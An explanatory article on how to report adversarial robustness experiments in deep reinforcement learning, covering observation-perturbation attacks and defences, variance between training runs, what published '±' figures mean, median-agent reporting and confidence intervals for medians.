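# Reporting robustness experiments in deep reinforcement learning: training-run variance, small gains and perturbation budgets

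## What does a robustness experiment in deep reinforcement learning measure?

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The network controls an agent, a program that receives an observation of its surroundings, takes an action, collects a numerical reward and receives the next observation. Researchers have trained such agents to play video games and steer simulated robots. A robustness experiment measures how much of its performance an agent keeps when something disturbs this loop, such as a sensor whose readings are slightly off. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested an agent that won the video game Pong 21–0. The same agent lost 21–0 when an attacker could change each pixel by at most 1/255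 of its range.

An agent's policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting position until the agent fails or time runs out. The return is the total reward collected in an episode, and many papers call it "episode reward". In Hopper, a standard test task, the agent controls a simulated one-legged robot. It observes 11 numbers that describe the robot's posture and motion, and it earns reward for hopping forward without falling over. A competent agent earns a return of somewhat over 3,000.

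Training starts from a random seed, a number that sets the program's random choices, such as the network's initial weights and the actions it tries. A training run is one complete execution of the training algorithm from one seed, and it produces one agent. Running the same algorithm from another seed produces a different agent, sometimes a much worse one. A method is therefore distinct from the agents it produces, but papers tend to give both the same name. In a results table, "PPO" may mean proximal policy optimisation, a widely used training algorithm, or one network trained with it.

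### Perturbed observations

Many papers on robust agents use the setting that Zhang and colleagues formalised in 2020. At each time step the environment is in a true state $s$. An attacker replaces it with a false observation $\hat{s}$, and the agent chooses its action from $\pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})$, where $\pi$ is its policy. The environment then moves on from the true $s$. A car with a faulty GPS reading is the authors' own example: the car stays where it is, but it steers by the reading and may hit a wall. The attacker must respect one constraint:

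$$\|\hat{s} - s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The left side is the largest change in any single component of the observation. The attacker may change all the components at once, each by at most ε, and may choose new changes at every step. The number ε is the perturbation budget. For simulated robots, the components are normalised first so that the same ε can be used for angles and speeds. The normalised value does not by itself give the size of the change in physical units. A complete threat model also states how often the attacker may act and what it knows about the agent. Some attacks need the weights of the agent's network, while others only need to run it. In all these experiments, training has ended and the policy is fixed.

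Let $J(\pi, \nu)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ when the attacker follows the rule $\nu$. Ideally, the experiment would measure the worst case, which is the minimum of $J(\pi, \nu)$ over all rules $\nu$ within the budget. Zhang and colleagues proved that finding this minimum is itself a reinforcement learning problem. The agent and the original environment together form the attacker's environment, the attacker's action is the false observation, and its reward is the negative of the agent's.

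That problem can be solved exactly in a very small environment, such as one with three states in which the attacker may pass off any state as any other. The policy that is best without an attacker has an expected return of 100 (with later rewards discounted slightly), but gets 0 under the worst attacker. A policy that tosses a coin in every state gets 50 either way, because it ignores its observations. Which of the two policies is better therefore depends on whether there is an attacker, and no single number can describe a policy's performance in both conditions.

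For most tasks with neural-network policies, experimenters cannot compute the exact minimum average return. Pong was a partial exception, because it was proved for one defended agent that no permitted perturbation changed any action in the tested episodes. Experimenters instead run the attackers they have and take the lowest average return, called the best-attack score. Apart from sampling error, the true worst case is at or below that score. A best-attack score can therefore show that an agent is fragile, but it cannot show that a stronger attacker would fail.

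### Attacks

Random noise draws an error for each component uniformly from the permitted range, without using the agent's network. It resembles sensor error more than a deliberate attack, and it is usually among the weakest attacks in a table. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the network to take several small steps in the direction that makes the agent less likely to choose its preferred action, and clips the result back into the permitted range. For agents that choose from a short list of actions, as in Atari games, the attack succeeds when the network picks a different action.

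The maximal action difference attack (MAD) searches for the permitted observation that changes the agent's distribution over actions the most. It doesn't estimate the value of the actions, so the changed action may be harmless. Robust Sarsa instead runs the agent first to fit an estimate of the return that follows each action in each state, then looks for the false observation that triggers the action with the lowest estimate. "Robust" refers to a penalty that stops the estimate from jumping when the action changes slightly. The penalty made the attack much stronger against a PPO agent on Hopper, whose return under attack was 779 with the penalty and 2,757 without it.

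These attacks compute each perturbation for the current step only, whereas a learned attacker can plan ahead. The learned attacker is a second neural network, trained by reinforcement learning against the fixed agent. Its reward is the negative of the agent's, so it can learn to do less damage now in order to do more later. It needs no access to the agent's weights. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced this attacker in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. They called it "optimal", with the quotation marks, because a trained network may not reach the theoretical optimum. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced the name now in use, SA-RL.

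Sun and colleagues also proposed an action-directed attacker, PA-AD. A trained "director" chooses the direction in which to push the agent's action, and an optimisation routine called the "actor" finds a permitted observation that pushes it that way. The director searches the space of actions, which is far smaller than the space of observations when observations are images, but PA-AD needs the agent's weights. In one test on Pong, where both attackers trained for the same number of steps, the agent scored 20 against SA-RL and −21 against PA-AD. An agent can therefore look robust because the attacker's training failed.

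### Defences

One family of defences, regularisation, adds a term to the training objective that penalises the policy for changing its action when a perturbation within the budget alters the observation.

- SA-PPO adds to PPO a penalty on the largest change in the action distribution that a permitted perturbation can cause.
- RADIAL builds its penalty from computed bounds on the network's outputs.
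- WocaR, which Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, proposed, combines such a penalty with an estimate of the policy's worst-case return, and trains the agent to raise that estimate.

The other family trains the agent against a learned attacker.

- ATLA alternates between updating the agent and updating an SA-RL attacker.
- PA-ATLA does the same with PA-AD.

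An agent's label may not list every change made to the base algorithm. The "ATLA-PPO" agents in Sun and colleagues' comparison also have a network with memory and an SA-PPO-style penalty, so their scores reflect the combined effect of three changes to PPO.

Other threat models perturb actions or dynamics instead of observations. An attacker who perturbs actions alters the agent's command before it takes effect. Perturbing the dynamics changes the environment, for example the robot's mass or the friction of the floor, while the agent still observes the true state. Budgets for these perturbations use different units from observation budgets, and an agent that withstands one kind of perturbation may not withstand another.

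### One row of a published table

The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues gives the following results for Hopper at ε = 0.075. Each entry is the average return over 50 episodes, plus or minus the standard deviation. The critic attack relies on the value estimate that PPO learns during training.

| Agent | No attack | Critic | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Robust Sarsa + MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
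| PPO | 3,168 ± 542 | 1,799 ± 935 | 2,915 ± 678 | 1,505 ± 382 | 779 ± 33 | 734 ± 45 |
| SA-PPO | 3,704 ± 2 | 3,698 ± 4 | 3,709 ± 24 | 3,443 ± 467 | 1,236 ± 50 | 1,224 ± 48 |

In the PPO row, the agent's natural return, which is the reward it collected per episode without an attack, was 3,168. When an attacker could shift each of the 11 readings by up to 0.075 on the normalised scale, the most damaging of five attacks cut the return to 734. The SA-PPO agent's return fell from 3,704 to 1,224, so it kept 33% of its natural return, compared with 23% for the PPO agent.

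The SA-RL attack later reduced these two scores to 636 and 1,076, and the PA-AD attack reduced them to 160 and 856. The papers on both attacks list natural returns of 3,167 and 3,705, so the attacks probably targeted the same two agents.

In symbols, the best-attack score of an agent is

$$\text{score} = \min_{k}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i(\pi, \nu_k, \varepsilon)$$

where $G_i$ is the return in episode $i$ of agent $\pi$ under attacker $\nu_k$ at budget ε. Somebody had to choose the training run that supplied $\pi$, the list of attackers, the episodes and the budget.

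The choice of training run is the easiest to miss. Each row above describes a single agent. Zhang and colleagues did not say with this table how they chose each agent, although for agents trained with another algorithm, DDPG, they reported the median of 11 training runs. In 2021 they trained 21 agents per setting, ranked them under the older attacks, and ran SA-RL on only the median agent.

If the evaluation had included only the critic attack and random noise, the SA-PPO agent's lowest score would have been 3,698 out of 3,704, and it would have looked invulnerable. An attack's name also doesn't determine its strength. Under random noise, the 2021 paper lists scores of 2,101 and 2,710 where the 2020 paper lists 2,915 and 3,709. If these are the same agents, the differences are far too large to come from chance variation over 50 episodes, so the noise or the test procedure must have changed.

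Episodes differ because they start from different positions and, in some experiments, because the agent samples its actions at random from its policy. Other experimenters, including Sun and colleagues, make the agent act deterministically. The episodes behind an average can be very unequal. Under SA-RL, the SA-PPO agent's average of 1,076 had a standard deviation of 791, which measures the spread among that one agent's episodes and doesn't include variation between training runs.

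The perturbation budget, ε, sets the scale of every score in the row. Zhang and colleagues also plotted returns at several values of ε, and the SA-PPO agents' lowest scores were higher than the PPO agents' lowest scores at each one. A table in the paper's appendix repeats the Robust Sarsa results for Hopper but labels them ε = 0.05, presumably by mistake. Anyone who copies the numbers from that table will compare them with the wrong experiments.

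### Claims about agents and claims about methods

A reader can take the Hopper rows to support any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

"This SA-PPO agent is robust" is a claim about one network. The table tests that claim directly, but it gives only an upper bound on the agent's worst-case return, which has since dropped from 1,224 to 856. The claim also needs a standard for what counts as robust, and the share of return an agent keeps under attack means little unless its natural return is reported too. For example, the same table lists a PPO agent that trained under attack at every step. Its return fell from 6.1 to 3.6 under attack, so it kept 59% of its natural return, a larger share than the SA-PPO agent kept, yet it could not hop.

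"SA-PPO yields robust agents" is a claim about what will happen when someone runs the algorithm again with a new seed. Testing it requires more training runs, because 5,000 episodes with one trained agent would describe the same network as 50. Zhang and colleagues trained each method at least 15 times per environment, attacked every agent, and found higher medians and quartiles for SA-PPO under the strongest attack. Their evidence for the method is in the box plots of these results, and the table adds little to it.

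The claim "SA-PPO beats PPO" requires a set of training runs for each method and equal treatment of both. Equal treatment means the same budget, the same effort spent attacking each agent, and the same effort spent tuning each training algorithm. Zhang and colleagues chose the strength of SA-PPO's penalty from six values, while the PPO baseline had no such setting to tune. But they did tune PPO's other settings on Humanoid, a harder task with a simulated human body. The published settings gave PPO a natural return of only about 2,000, so they searched for better ones and reached about 5,000. SA-PPO earned more than 6,000 and did about as well with the old settings. If they had kept the old settings for both methods, SA-PPO's lead in natural return would have been over 4,000 instead of a little over 1,000, and most of it would have come from a badly tuned baseline.

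## How much do results differ between training runs, and what does the "±" show?

Rerunning a training algorithm from a new seed can change the agent's average return by hundreds of points, and sometimes by more than a thousand. The size of the change depends on the algorithm, the task and the code. In the main tables of the 2020 and 2021 papers by Zhang and colleagues, the "±" is the spread in return among 50 episodes of one agent, so it doesn't measure the variation between training runs.

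### Ten runs of one algorithm

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained ten agents with TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, on HalfCheetah, a task in which the agent makes a simulated two-legged robot run. Only the seed differed between runs. They split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average return over training. The two curves were so far apart that they could have come from different algorithms. A t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the variation inside each group, gave t = 9.09 and p = 0.0016. Taken at face value, this p-value means that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in fewer than two in a thousand experiments.

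That p-value is probably too small, because the test covered the whole of training and successive points on a training curve are not independent. A run that is ahead after a million steps will usually still be ahead a little later. Some of the 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five will also put most of the good runs in the same group. The experiment shows that averages of five runs can mislead, but not how often they do. Even so, Henderson and colleagues pointed to published papers that averaged fewer than five runs, or that reported only the best few from a larger set.

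Their tables also allow a rough estimate of how far single runs differ. To make it, one needs to keep three quantities apart:

- The standard deviation describes the spread of individual results, here the average returns of individual agents.
- The standard error describes the uncertainty of an average. For n independent runs, it is the standard deviation divided by √n.
- A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments.

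Five runs of one implementation of the DDPG algorithm on Hopper had an average return of 1,632 with a standard error of 459. The standard deviation among the runs was therefore about 459 × √5 = 1,026. Another table lists the same average, presumably from the same runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 607 to 2,370. An author could accurately report 1,632 ± 1,026 (standard deviation), 1,632 ± 459 (standard error) or the confidence interval, which extends 1,025 below the average and 738 above it.

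The interval comes from bootstrapping, which redraws the observed results at random 10,000 times and records how much the average moves. The textbook formula for five runs instead multiplies the standard error by 2.78, and would give an interval of 358 to 2,906. With so few runs, the width of either interval is only a rough estimate.

PPO's results varied much less between runs on Hopper than on HalfCheetah. On Hopper, one implementation averaged 2,790 with a standard error of 62, which implies a standard deviation of about 139 among runs. On HalfCheetah, the same implementation averaged 2,201 with a standard error of 323, which implies a standard deviation of about 722, roughly five times as large. PPO therefore has no single between-run variance that researchers can apply to a new experiment.

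### Variation within a single agent

A trained agent's scores can vary widely without retraining. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, trained agents with three algorithms on five Atari games, using ten seeds for each combination. Each of the 150 agents then played its game 100 times.

On Breakout, the PPO agents' scores covered nearly the whole range possible in the first level, with an average of 209.3 and a standard error of 3.2. If that standard error is based on all 1,000 games, the standard deviation of a single game's score was about 100. If each agent played only ten games, the agents' averages would then vary with a standard deviation of about 32, even if all the agents were equally good. A researcher could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the seed.

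For A2C on Q*bert, each agent's scores fell into two clusters. The overall average, 2,425, lay between them, among the scores the agents got least often. On Space Invaders, two clusters appeared only when Clary and colleagues pooled the scores of all ten agents. A histogram with two peaks can therefore come from agents that are each erratic, or from a mix of consistently better and consistently worse agents. These are different problems for anyone who wants to use such an agent, and they can only be told apart if each agent's scores are kept separate.

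### Why more episodes do not replace more agents

A simple model separates the two sources of variation. Let $Y_{ij}$ be the return of agent $i$ in episode $j$:

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + r_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the method's mean return over all the agents it might produce, $r_i$ is the amount by which agent $i$'s own long-run average differs from that mean, and $e_{ij}$ is the luck of the episode. The standard deviation of the run effects $r_i$ is $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, and that of the episode effects is $\sigma_{\text{episode}}$. If an experimenter trains $n$ agents independently and tests each for $m$ episodes, the variance of the overall average is

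$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{nm}$$

The number of episodes per agent, $m$, appears only in the second term, so testing each agent on more episodes shrinks that term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression, and the table below gives it for a case in which both standard deviations are 800.

| Agents trained | Episodes per agent | Total episodes | Standard error of the method's mean |
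|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 808 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 800 |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 256 |
| 10 | 500 | 5,000 | 253 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 119 |

Running 5,000 episodes instead of 50 with one agent reduces the standard error by 8 points, while training nine more agents reduces it by 552. In most experiments, however, training more agents takes more compute than running more episodes.

The value of 800 is an assumption, but a plausible one. The DDPG runs on Hopper had a between-run standard deviation of about 1,026, and the median DDPG agent on Hopper in the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues had a standard deviation of 762 among its episodes. PPO is steadier. Its standard deviation on Hopper was 139 between runs, and the undefended PPO agent in the 2020 table had a standard deviation of 542 between episodes. With these values, testing one agent for 50 episodes gives a standard error of about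 159.

Two shortcuts give standard errors that are far too small. The first divides the episode standard deviation of a single agent by √50, which gives 113 in the example with 800. This is the right uncertainty for that agent's own average, but only a seventh of the uncertainty about the method. The second pools 500 episodes from ten agents and treats them as independent results, which gives about 51 instead of the correct 256. The correct figure comes from averaging each agent's episodes first, then dividing the standard deviation of those ten averages by √10. The ten averages already contain the variation between agents and between episodes, so the two don't need to be estimated separately.

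Under the model, every agent has the same episode variance. This is false for the Hopper agents in the 2020 table, whose standard deviations without an attack were 2 for SA-PPO and 542 for PPO. The formula still holds if $\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2$ stands for the average of the agents' episode variances, but it doesn't apply if the experimenter picks the agent to report after seeing the scores. Clary and colleagues warn that picking the highest score favours agents and methods with variable results. If run effects are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 800, the best of ten agents will on average be about 1,230 points above the method's mean. Testing the chosen agent again on fresh episodes corrects for its luck in the first test, but its new score still tends to overstate the method's mean because the agent was picked as the best of ten.

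### Variation in attacked return

A claim that a method yields robust agents depends on how much return under attack varies between training runs, and published figures for this variance are harder to find. The box plots in the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues have no printed values, and their caption gives the number of agents as both "at least 15" and 30. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues reported scores only for the median agents.

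In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) trained five agents from different seeds on each of two tasks in which the agent drives a simulated robot to a goal. All the agents did well without an attack. They also trained attackers to alter the driving commands and bring the robot to a different place. Attackers that saw only the agent's commands and the distance to the attacker's goal learned to divert four of the five agents on the easier task, Point-Goal. On the harder task, Car-Goal, only two of the five attackers made much progress.

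Lee and colleagues then trained another 15 agents on Car-Goal, each with its own attacker. Across all 20 agents, attackers earned less reward against those that often issued commands at the limit of the permitted range. An attacker can also fail through bad luck in its own training, but that alone would not produce this correlation, so some of the variation probably came from the agents.

They also took five agents that the attackers had been able to divert and continued training them under attack to make them robust. Three of the five became robust. New attackers, trained afterwards against all five, had trouble with the same three and succeeded against the other two, so the outcome didn't depend on the particular attackers used in training. If we treat the five as a random sample of vulnerable agents, an exact 95% confidence interval for the defence's success rate runs from about 15% to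 95%.

The average doesn't show this split. The attacker brought the robot to its own goal 10.8 times per episode before the extra training and 6.0 times afterwards, so Lee and colleagues say the defence cut the attacks' success by about half. But the average would be the same if two agents were still at 11 and three were at about 2.7, and then no agent's vulnerability would have halved. The "±" after these averages rose from 3.0 to 4.9, as one would expect if the defence had worked for only some agents.

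Attacked return may well vary more between training runs than natural return. Natural return depends on what an agent does when its observations are correct. Two agents may act almost identically on correct observations, yet when a reading shifts by 0.05, one may change its action sharply while the other barely reacts. Ordinary training does little to favor the second agent, so which one a run produces may depend on the seed.

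A theorem by Zhang and colleagues connects this sensitivity to the damage an attacker can do:

$$\max_s \left\{V(s) - \tilde{V}(s)\right\} \le \alpha \, \max_{s,\,\hat{s}} D_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big)$$

$V(s)$ is the agent's expected return from state $s$ without an attack, with later rewards discounted, and $\tilde{V}(s)$ is the same quantity under the worst permitted attacker. The total variation distance $D_{\text{TV}}$ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much a false observation $\hat{s}$ changes the probabilities of the agent's actions. If no permitted perturbation changes them much, the attacker cannot lower the expected return much.

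However, the constant $\alpha$ is very large. With the discount factor of 0.99 that they used for PPO, it is about 19,800 times the largest reward for a single step. The discounted return can never fall by more than 200 times that reward, so the bound is informative only when $D_{\text{TV}}$ stays below about 0.01. A large $D_{\text{TV}}$ also doesn't imply a large loss, since an agent may change its action sharply without losing any reward. The theorem explains why sensitivity matters, but it can't be used to predict how far the attacked returns of 20 agents will differ.

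Agents may also differ in the strategy they learn. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo et al., 2025) describes an agent that can cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. The narrow bridge is better in clear weather, but the wide one may be better in fog. If the detour reduces the return only slightly, two training runs could produce agents that use different bridges but have nearly the same natural return, and the difference would show only under an attack on their observations.

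Similar natural returns can go with very different attacked returns. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested an ATLA agent with a memory and a smoothness penalty on Hopper at several points during training. After 20% of training, its natural return was 3,440, and the Robust Sarsa attack cut this to 716. After 80%, the natural return was 4% higher, at 3,569, while the attacked return had more than quadrupled to 3,181. By the end of training, the attacked return had dropped back to 2,244. These figures compare stages of training rather than separate runs, so they don't measure how much results vary between runs.

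Attacked return may generally vary more between runs, but this is unproven and cannot be true in every case. If an attack drives every agent a method produces to the lowest possible score, as it did the undefended agent on Pong, the attacked returns don't vary at all. The spread is probably largest when a defence works in some runs and fails in others, as it did for the five agents above. A single agent is then an especially poor guide to the method.

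### What the "±" means in published results

Authors use "±", and error bars in graphs, for several different quantities, sometimes within one paper. A recent example from outside adversarial robustness is *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training policies to steer magnetically driven microrobots through simulated blood vessels.

| Work | Quantity shown | Results it is based on |
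|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020, main tables | Standard deviation | 50 episodes of one agent |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2021, main tables | Standard deviation | 50 episodes of the median agent out of 21 |
| Henderson and colleagues, network comparisons | Standard error | 5 training runs |
| Lee and colleagues, success rates | No definition; probably standard deviation | 10 episodes from each of 5 agents |
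| Sun and colleagues, 2026, training curves | 95% confidence interval | 10 training runs |
| Sun and colleagues, 2026, comparison of rewards | Standard deviation | 5 trials of 10,000 trajectories each |

In the 2021 paper, the undefended PPO agent on Hopper scores 636 ± 9 under the best attack. The 9 measures the spread across 50 episodes of one network. It doesn't include the other 20 PPO agents that Zhang and colleagues trained, so it doesn't show that PPO's return under attack is known to within 9 points. The spread is small presumably because the attack made the robot fall at about the same moment in each episode.

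Two agents can differ in average return even when their ± ranges overlap widely, so it is also a mistake to read overlap as a sign that they are about equally robust. In the same table, the SA-PPO agent scores 1,076 ± 791 under the strongest attacks found, and the ATLA agent with a memory and a smoothness penalty scores 1,772 ± 802. Each average has a standard error of only about 113, and the gap of 696 is more than four times the standard error of the difference. These two agents therefore almost certainly differ in average return under those attacks. Whether the two methods differ depends on $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, and neither 791 nor 802 gives any information about it.

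The reader has to work out what the "±" means in Lee and colleagues' results. They averaged over all episodes and seeds, and their first table of success rates contains only multiples of 0.02, which fits counts averaged over 50 episodes. If the "±" is the standard deviation of those 50 counts, it combines differences among the five agents with random variation across each agent's ten episodes, and nobody can separate the two using that figure alone.

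Error bars may be ambiguous even when they are clearly labelled. Sun and colleagues (2026) state that the error bars in their comparison of rewards are standard deviations across five independent trials. They report these trials for each combination of policy and scene, which suggests that they tested one trained policy five times. In that case, the bars show only how much an average over 10,000 trajectories fluctuates, which is a hundredth of the spread among single trajectories. If each trial was a new training run, the bars show variation between runs, and a short bar would mean that the method works reliably.

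## How should a set of training runs be summarised?

Training a method 21 times produces 21 agents, each with its own return under attack, but a results table usually gives one number per method. In work on perturbed observations, researchers often rank the agents by their lowest return under attack and report the score of the median agent. This protects readers from being misled by a lucky run, but it also leaves out the runs in which the defence failed, which matter most to anyone who will train and use a single agent.

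### The median agent

Zhang and colleagues used this convention for their 11 DDPG agents per setting in 2020, citing the large variance between runs. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues raised the number to 21. Nakanishi and colleagues kept the convention in 2025, with a table of "median seed models" for ten methods on four tasks. An odd number of agents is convenient because it leaves exactly one in the middle.

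The main argument for the convention is that it prevents cherry-picking. If runs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 800, as in the earlier example, the best of 21 agents will on average score about 1,500 points above the method's mean. The median agent's score has no such bias and typically differs from the mean by a little over 200 points. A few disastrous runs also have little effect on it.

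Using the median agent also saves compute. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues ranked the 21 agents under four older attacks and ran SA-RL only on the median one. This took 100 to 200 attackers, each trained with different hyperparameters. Doing the same for all 21 agents would have taken 2,100 to 4,200 attackers per setting, and the paper covers seven methods on four tasks.

A third advantage is that the median agent, unlike the average of 21 agents, is a real network, so researchers can release it and others can attack it again years later with a stronger method.

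Results for the median agent even seem to replicate fairly well. Nakanishi and colleagues trained new ATLA agents with the settings from the 2021 paper and picked the median agents from their own runs. The table below gives the average returns in both papers on Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d (a simulated two-legged robot) and Ant (a four-legged one). All the agents have a memory, and all but those on Walker2d were trained with a smoothness penalty.

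| Task | No attack, 2021 / 2025 | Robust Sarsa, 2021 / 2025 | SA-RL, 2021 / 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,291 / 3,484 | 2,244 / 2,158 | 1,772 / 1,806 |
| Walker2d | 3,920 / 3,948 | 3,219 / 3,425 | 3,463 / 3,416 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,157 / 5,082 | 4,806 / 4,520 | 5,058 / 3,504 |
| Ant | 5,359 / 5,433 | 4,136 / 3,825 | 3,765 / 2,726 |

Under Robust Sarsa, the two papers' scores differ by at most 8%. Under SA-RL, they are nearly the same on Hopper and Walker2d, but the 2025 scores are about 30% lower on HalfCheetah and Ant. The 2025 agents may be less robust on those tasks, or the 2025 attackers may be better trained, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

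### What the median agent leaves out

The median agent's score doesn't show how much worse the lower half of a method's runs are. Of the five agents that Lee and colleagues retrained under attack, three became robust and two did not. The median agent would be one of the three, so a table that listed only that agent would make the defence look successful.

More runs do not fully solve this problem. If a defence succeeds in 60% of runs, the median of 21 agents will still come from a failed run in 17% of experiments. Two careful teams could therefore each train 21 agents with the same method and publish very different median scores.

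Ranking agents with the older attacks saves compute, but the agent in the middle under those attacks may not be in the middle under SA-RL. In the 2021 Hopper results, an agent trained against the critic attack had a lowest score of 1,219 under the four ranking attacks, compared with 794 for the undefended PPO agent. Under SA-RL, the order reversed, with the critic-trained agent scoring 291 and the PPO agent 636. These agents come from different methods, so the results don't show how often the order changes among agents of one method, but they do show that a ranking under weak attacks is poor evidence of the ranking under a strong one.

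Natural returns in such a table need particular care. Zhang and colleagues chose each agent for its attacked return, so its natural return can lie anywhere in the method's range. On Hopper, the median ATLA agent without a memory has a natural return of 2,559, against 3,167 for the median PPO agent. This gap of about 600 points is weak evidence that ATLA lowers returns when there is no attack, because it compares only one agent per method. Comparing the median of all 21 natural returns for each method would be better and would need no extra training.

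The median also doesn't protect against a lucky choice of settings. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues set the strength of SA-PPO's penalty by training 21 agents at each strength and keeping the strength with the best median agent. If six strengths are equally good and runs again have a standard deviation of 800, the best of the six medians will be about 270 points too high on average. Training 21 new agents at the chosen strength would remove this bias.

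Some papers show the spread elsewhere, as the 2020 paper does with its box plots of all the PPO and DDPG agents. Its appendix also has similar-looking box plots of 50 episodes from a single agent, so readers have to check the captions. Nakanishi and colleagues shade their training curves by the standard deviation between seeds, but those curves show returns without an attack. A method can have consistent returns across seeds without an attack and still produce agents that differ greatly in robustness.

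### A confidence interval for the median

Researchers who have scores for all their agents can calculate a confidence interval for the median without assuming that the scores follow a normal distribution or any other particular shape. The interval runs from one of the sorted scores to another. Its confidence level comes from the binomial distribution, because each score is as likely to fall above the true median as below it, like a fair coin toss.

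Let $m$ be the method's true median, the score that half of all possible runs would exceed. Each new agent has a probability of ½ of scoring below $m$. With 21 independent runs, the number $B$ of agents that score below $m$ therefore follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(B = k) = \binom{21}{k}\frac{1}{2^{21}}$$

Now sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the interval from the 6th to the 16th. The whole interval lies above $m$ only if five or fewer agents scored below $m$. It lies below $m$ only if 16 or more did. These two events are equally likely, so the probability of a miss is

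$$2 \times \frac{1 + 21 + 210 + 1{,}330 + 5{,}985 + 20{,}349}{2{,}097{,}152} \approx 0.027$$

and the interval has a confidence level of about 97%. The next narrower choice, from the 7th score to the 15th, has only 92%. The same calculation works for any number of runs:

| Training runs | Interval for the median | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | lowest to highest | 75% |
| 5 | lowest to highest | 94% |
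| 8 | 2nd to 7th | 93% |
| 11 | 2nd to 10th | 99% |
| 21 | 6th to 16th | 97% |

With three runs, all the agents fall on the same side of the true median in one experiment out of four, so even the full range of results covers the median only 75% of the time. At least six runs are needed for the full range to cover it at least 95% of the time.

An interval with a high confidence level can still be wide. If scores are normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of 800, the 6th and 16th of 21 ranked scores will be about 1,000 points apart, which is more than many of the differences between defences in published tables.

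The method also needs a score for every agent under the same attacks. The 2021 paper reports SA-RL scores only for the median agents, so no one can build an interval around them. Running SA-RL on the agents ranked 6th and 16th as well would take three times the compute, compared with 21 times for running it on every agent. This would give an approximate interval as long as SA-RL does not change the agents' ranking too much.

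### Pooling runs across tasks

Researchers can also get more out of a few runs by combining tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) examines how researchers summarise results across many Atari games. Games have different scoring systems, so researchers first rescale each score so that 0 matches an agent that acts at random and 1 matches an average human player. They then commonly average the runs on each game and report the median of these averages. This is a median over games, not the score of the median agent.

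The case study used Atari 100k, a benchmark in which an agent gets only 100,000 steps of experience, or two to three hours of play, in each of 26 games. Most published results came from three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on every game and tested each agent for 100 episodes. They then drew random sets of 3 to 100 of these runs to see what results smaller experiments would have produced.

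The medians varied a lot. Published medians put the algorithm OTR ahead of another, DER, but the larger experiment suggested that DER may be better. The median was also biased, because the median of noisy averages generally differs from the median of the true averages. For the algorithm SPR, the typical result with five runs differed from the result with 100 runs by 0.03, while SPR's average lead over a rival, DrQ(ε), was only 0.08. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that medians needed 50 to 100 runs per game, far more than most projects can run.

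Another test compared SPR with itself after raising one set of scores by a fixed percentage, so the true gain was known. Using the median, it took 25 runs to support a claim of improvement when the true gain was 25%, and 100 runs when it was 10%.

Their preferred summary is the interquartile mean (IQM), which pools the scores from all games and runs, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. The IQM is less easily dominated by a few extreme scores than the mean is, and it uses more of the data than the median does. In the case study, it detected a given improvement with far fewer runs.

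To estimate uncertainty, they recommend a stratified bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the runs within each game, so that every game keeps its share of the data, and recalculates the summary each time. The middle 95% of these summaries form the confidence interval.

They also recommend plotting a performance profile. If $x_{m,n}$ is the rescaled score of run $n$ on task $m$, with $M$ tasks and $N$ runs on each, the profile at a threshold $\tau$ is the share of all scores above it:

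$$\hat{F}(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[x_{m,n} > \tau\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the scores are returns under attack, a reader could look up how many of the trained agents kept at least half, or any other share, of a reference return.

The IQM suits robustness experiments less well, because they tend to use only a few tasks. With four tasks, the lowest quarter of the scores, which the IQM discards, can be every run on one task. The 2021 results for ATLA without a memory come close to this. As a share of the undefended PPO agent's natural return, the median ATLA agents' best-attack scores were 0.31 on Hopper, 0.49 on Walker2d, 0.30 on HalfCheetah and 0.01 on Ant.

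On a four-task robustness benchmark, the IQM can stay the same despite complete failure on one task. Agarwal and colleagues raise a similar objection to the median over games, which may not change when almost half the games score zero. If every run had scored about the same as the median agent for its task, the IQM would be 0.31 and the mean 0.28. The IQM would still be 0.31 if the Ant agents had done as badly as the undefended one, which ended with a negative return because the attacker made it walk backwards. A performance profile would show that failure as a drop near zero.

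### How many runs does a bootstrap interval need?

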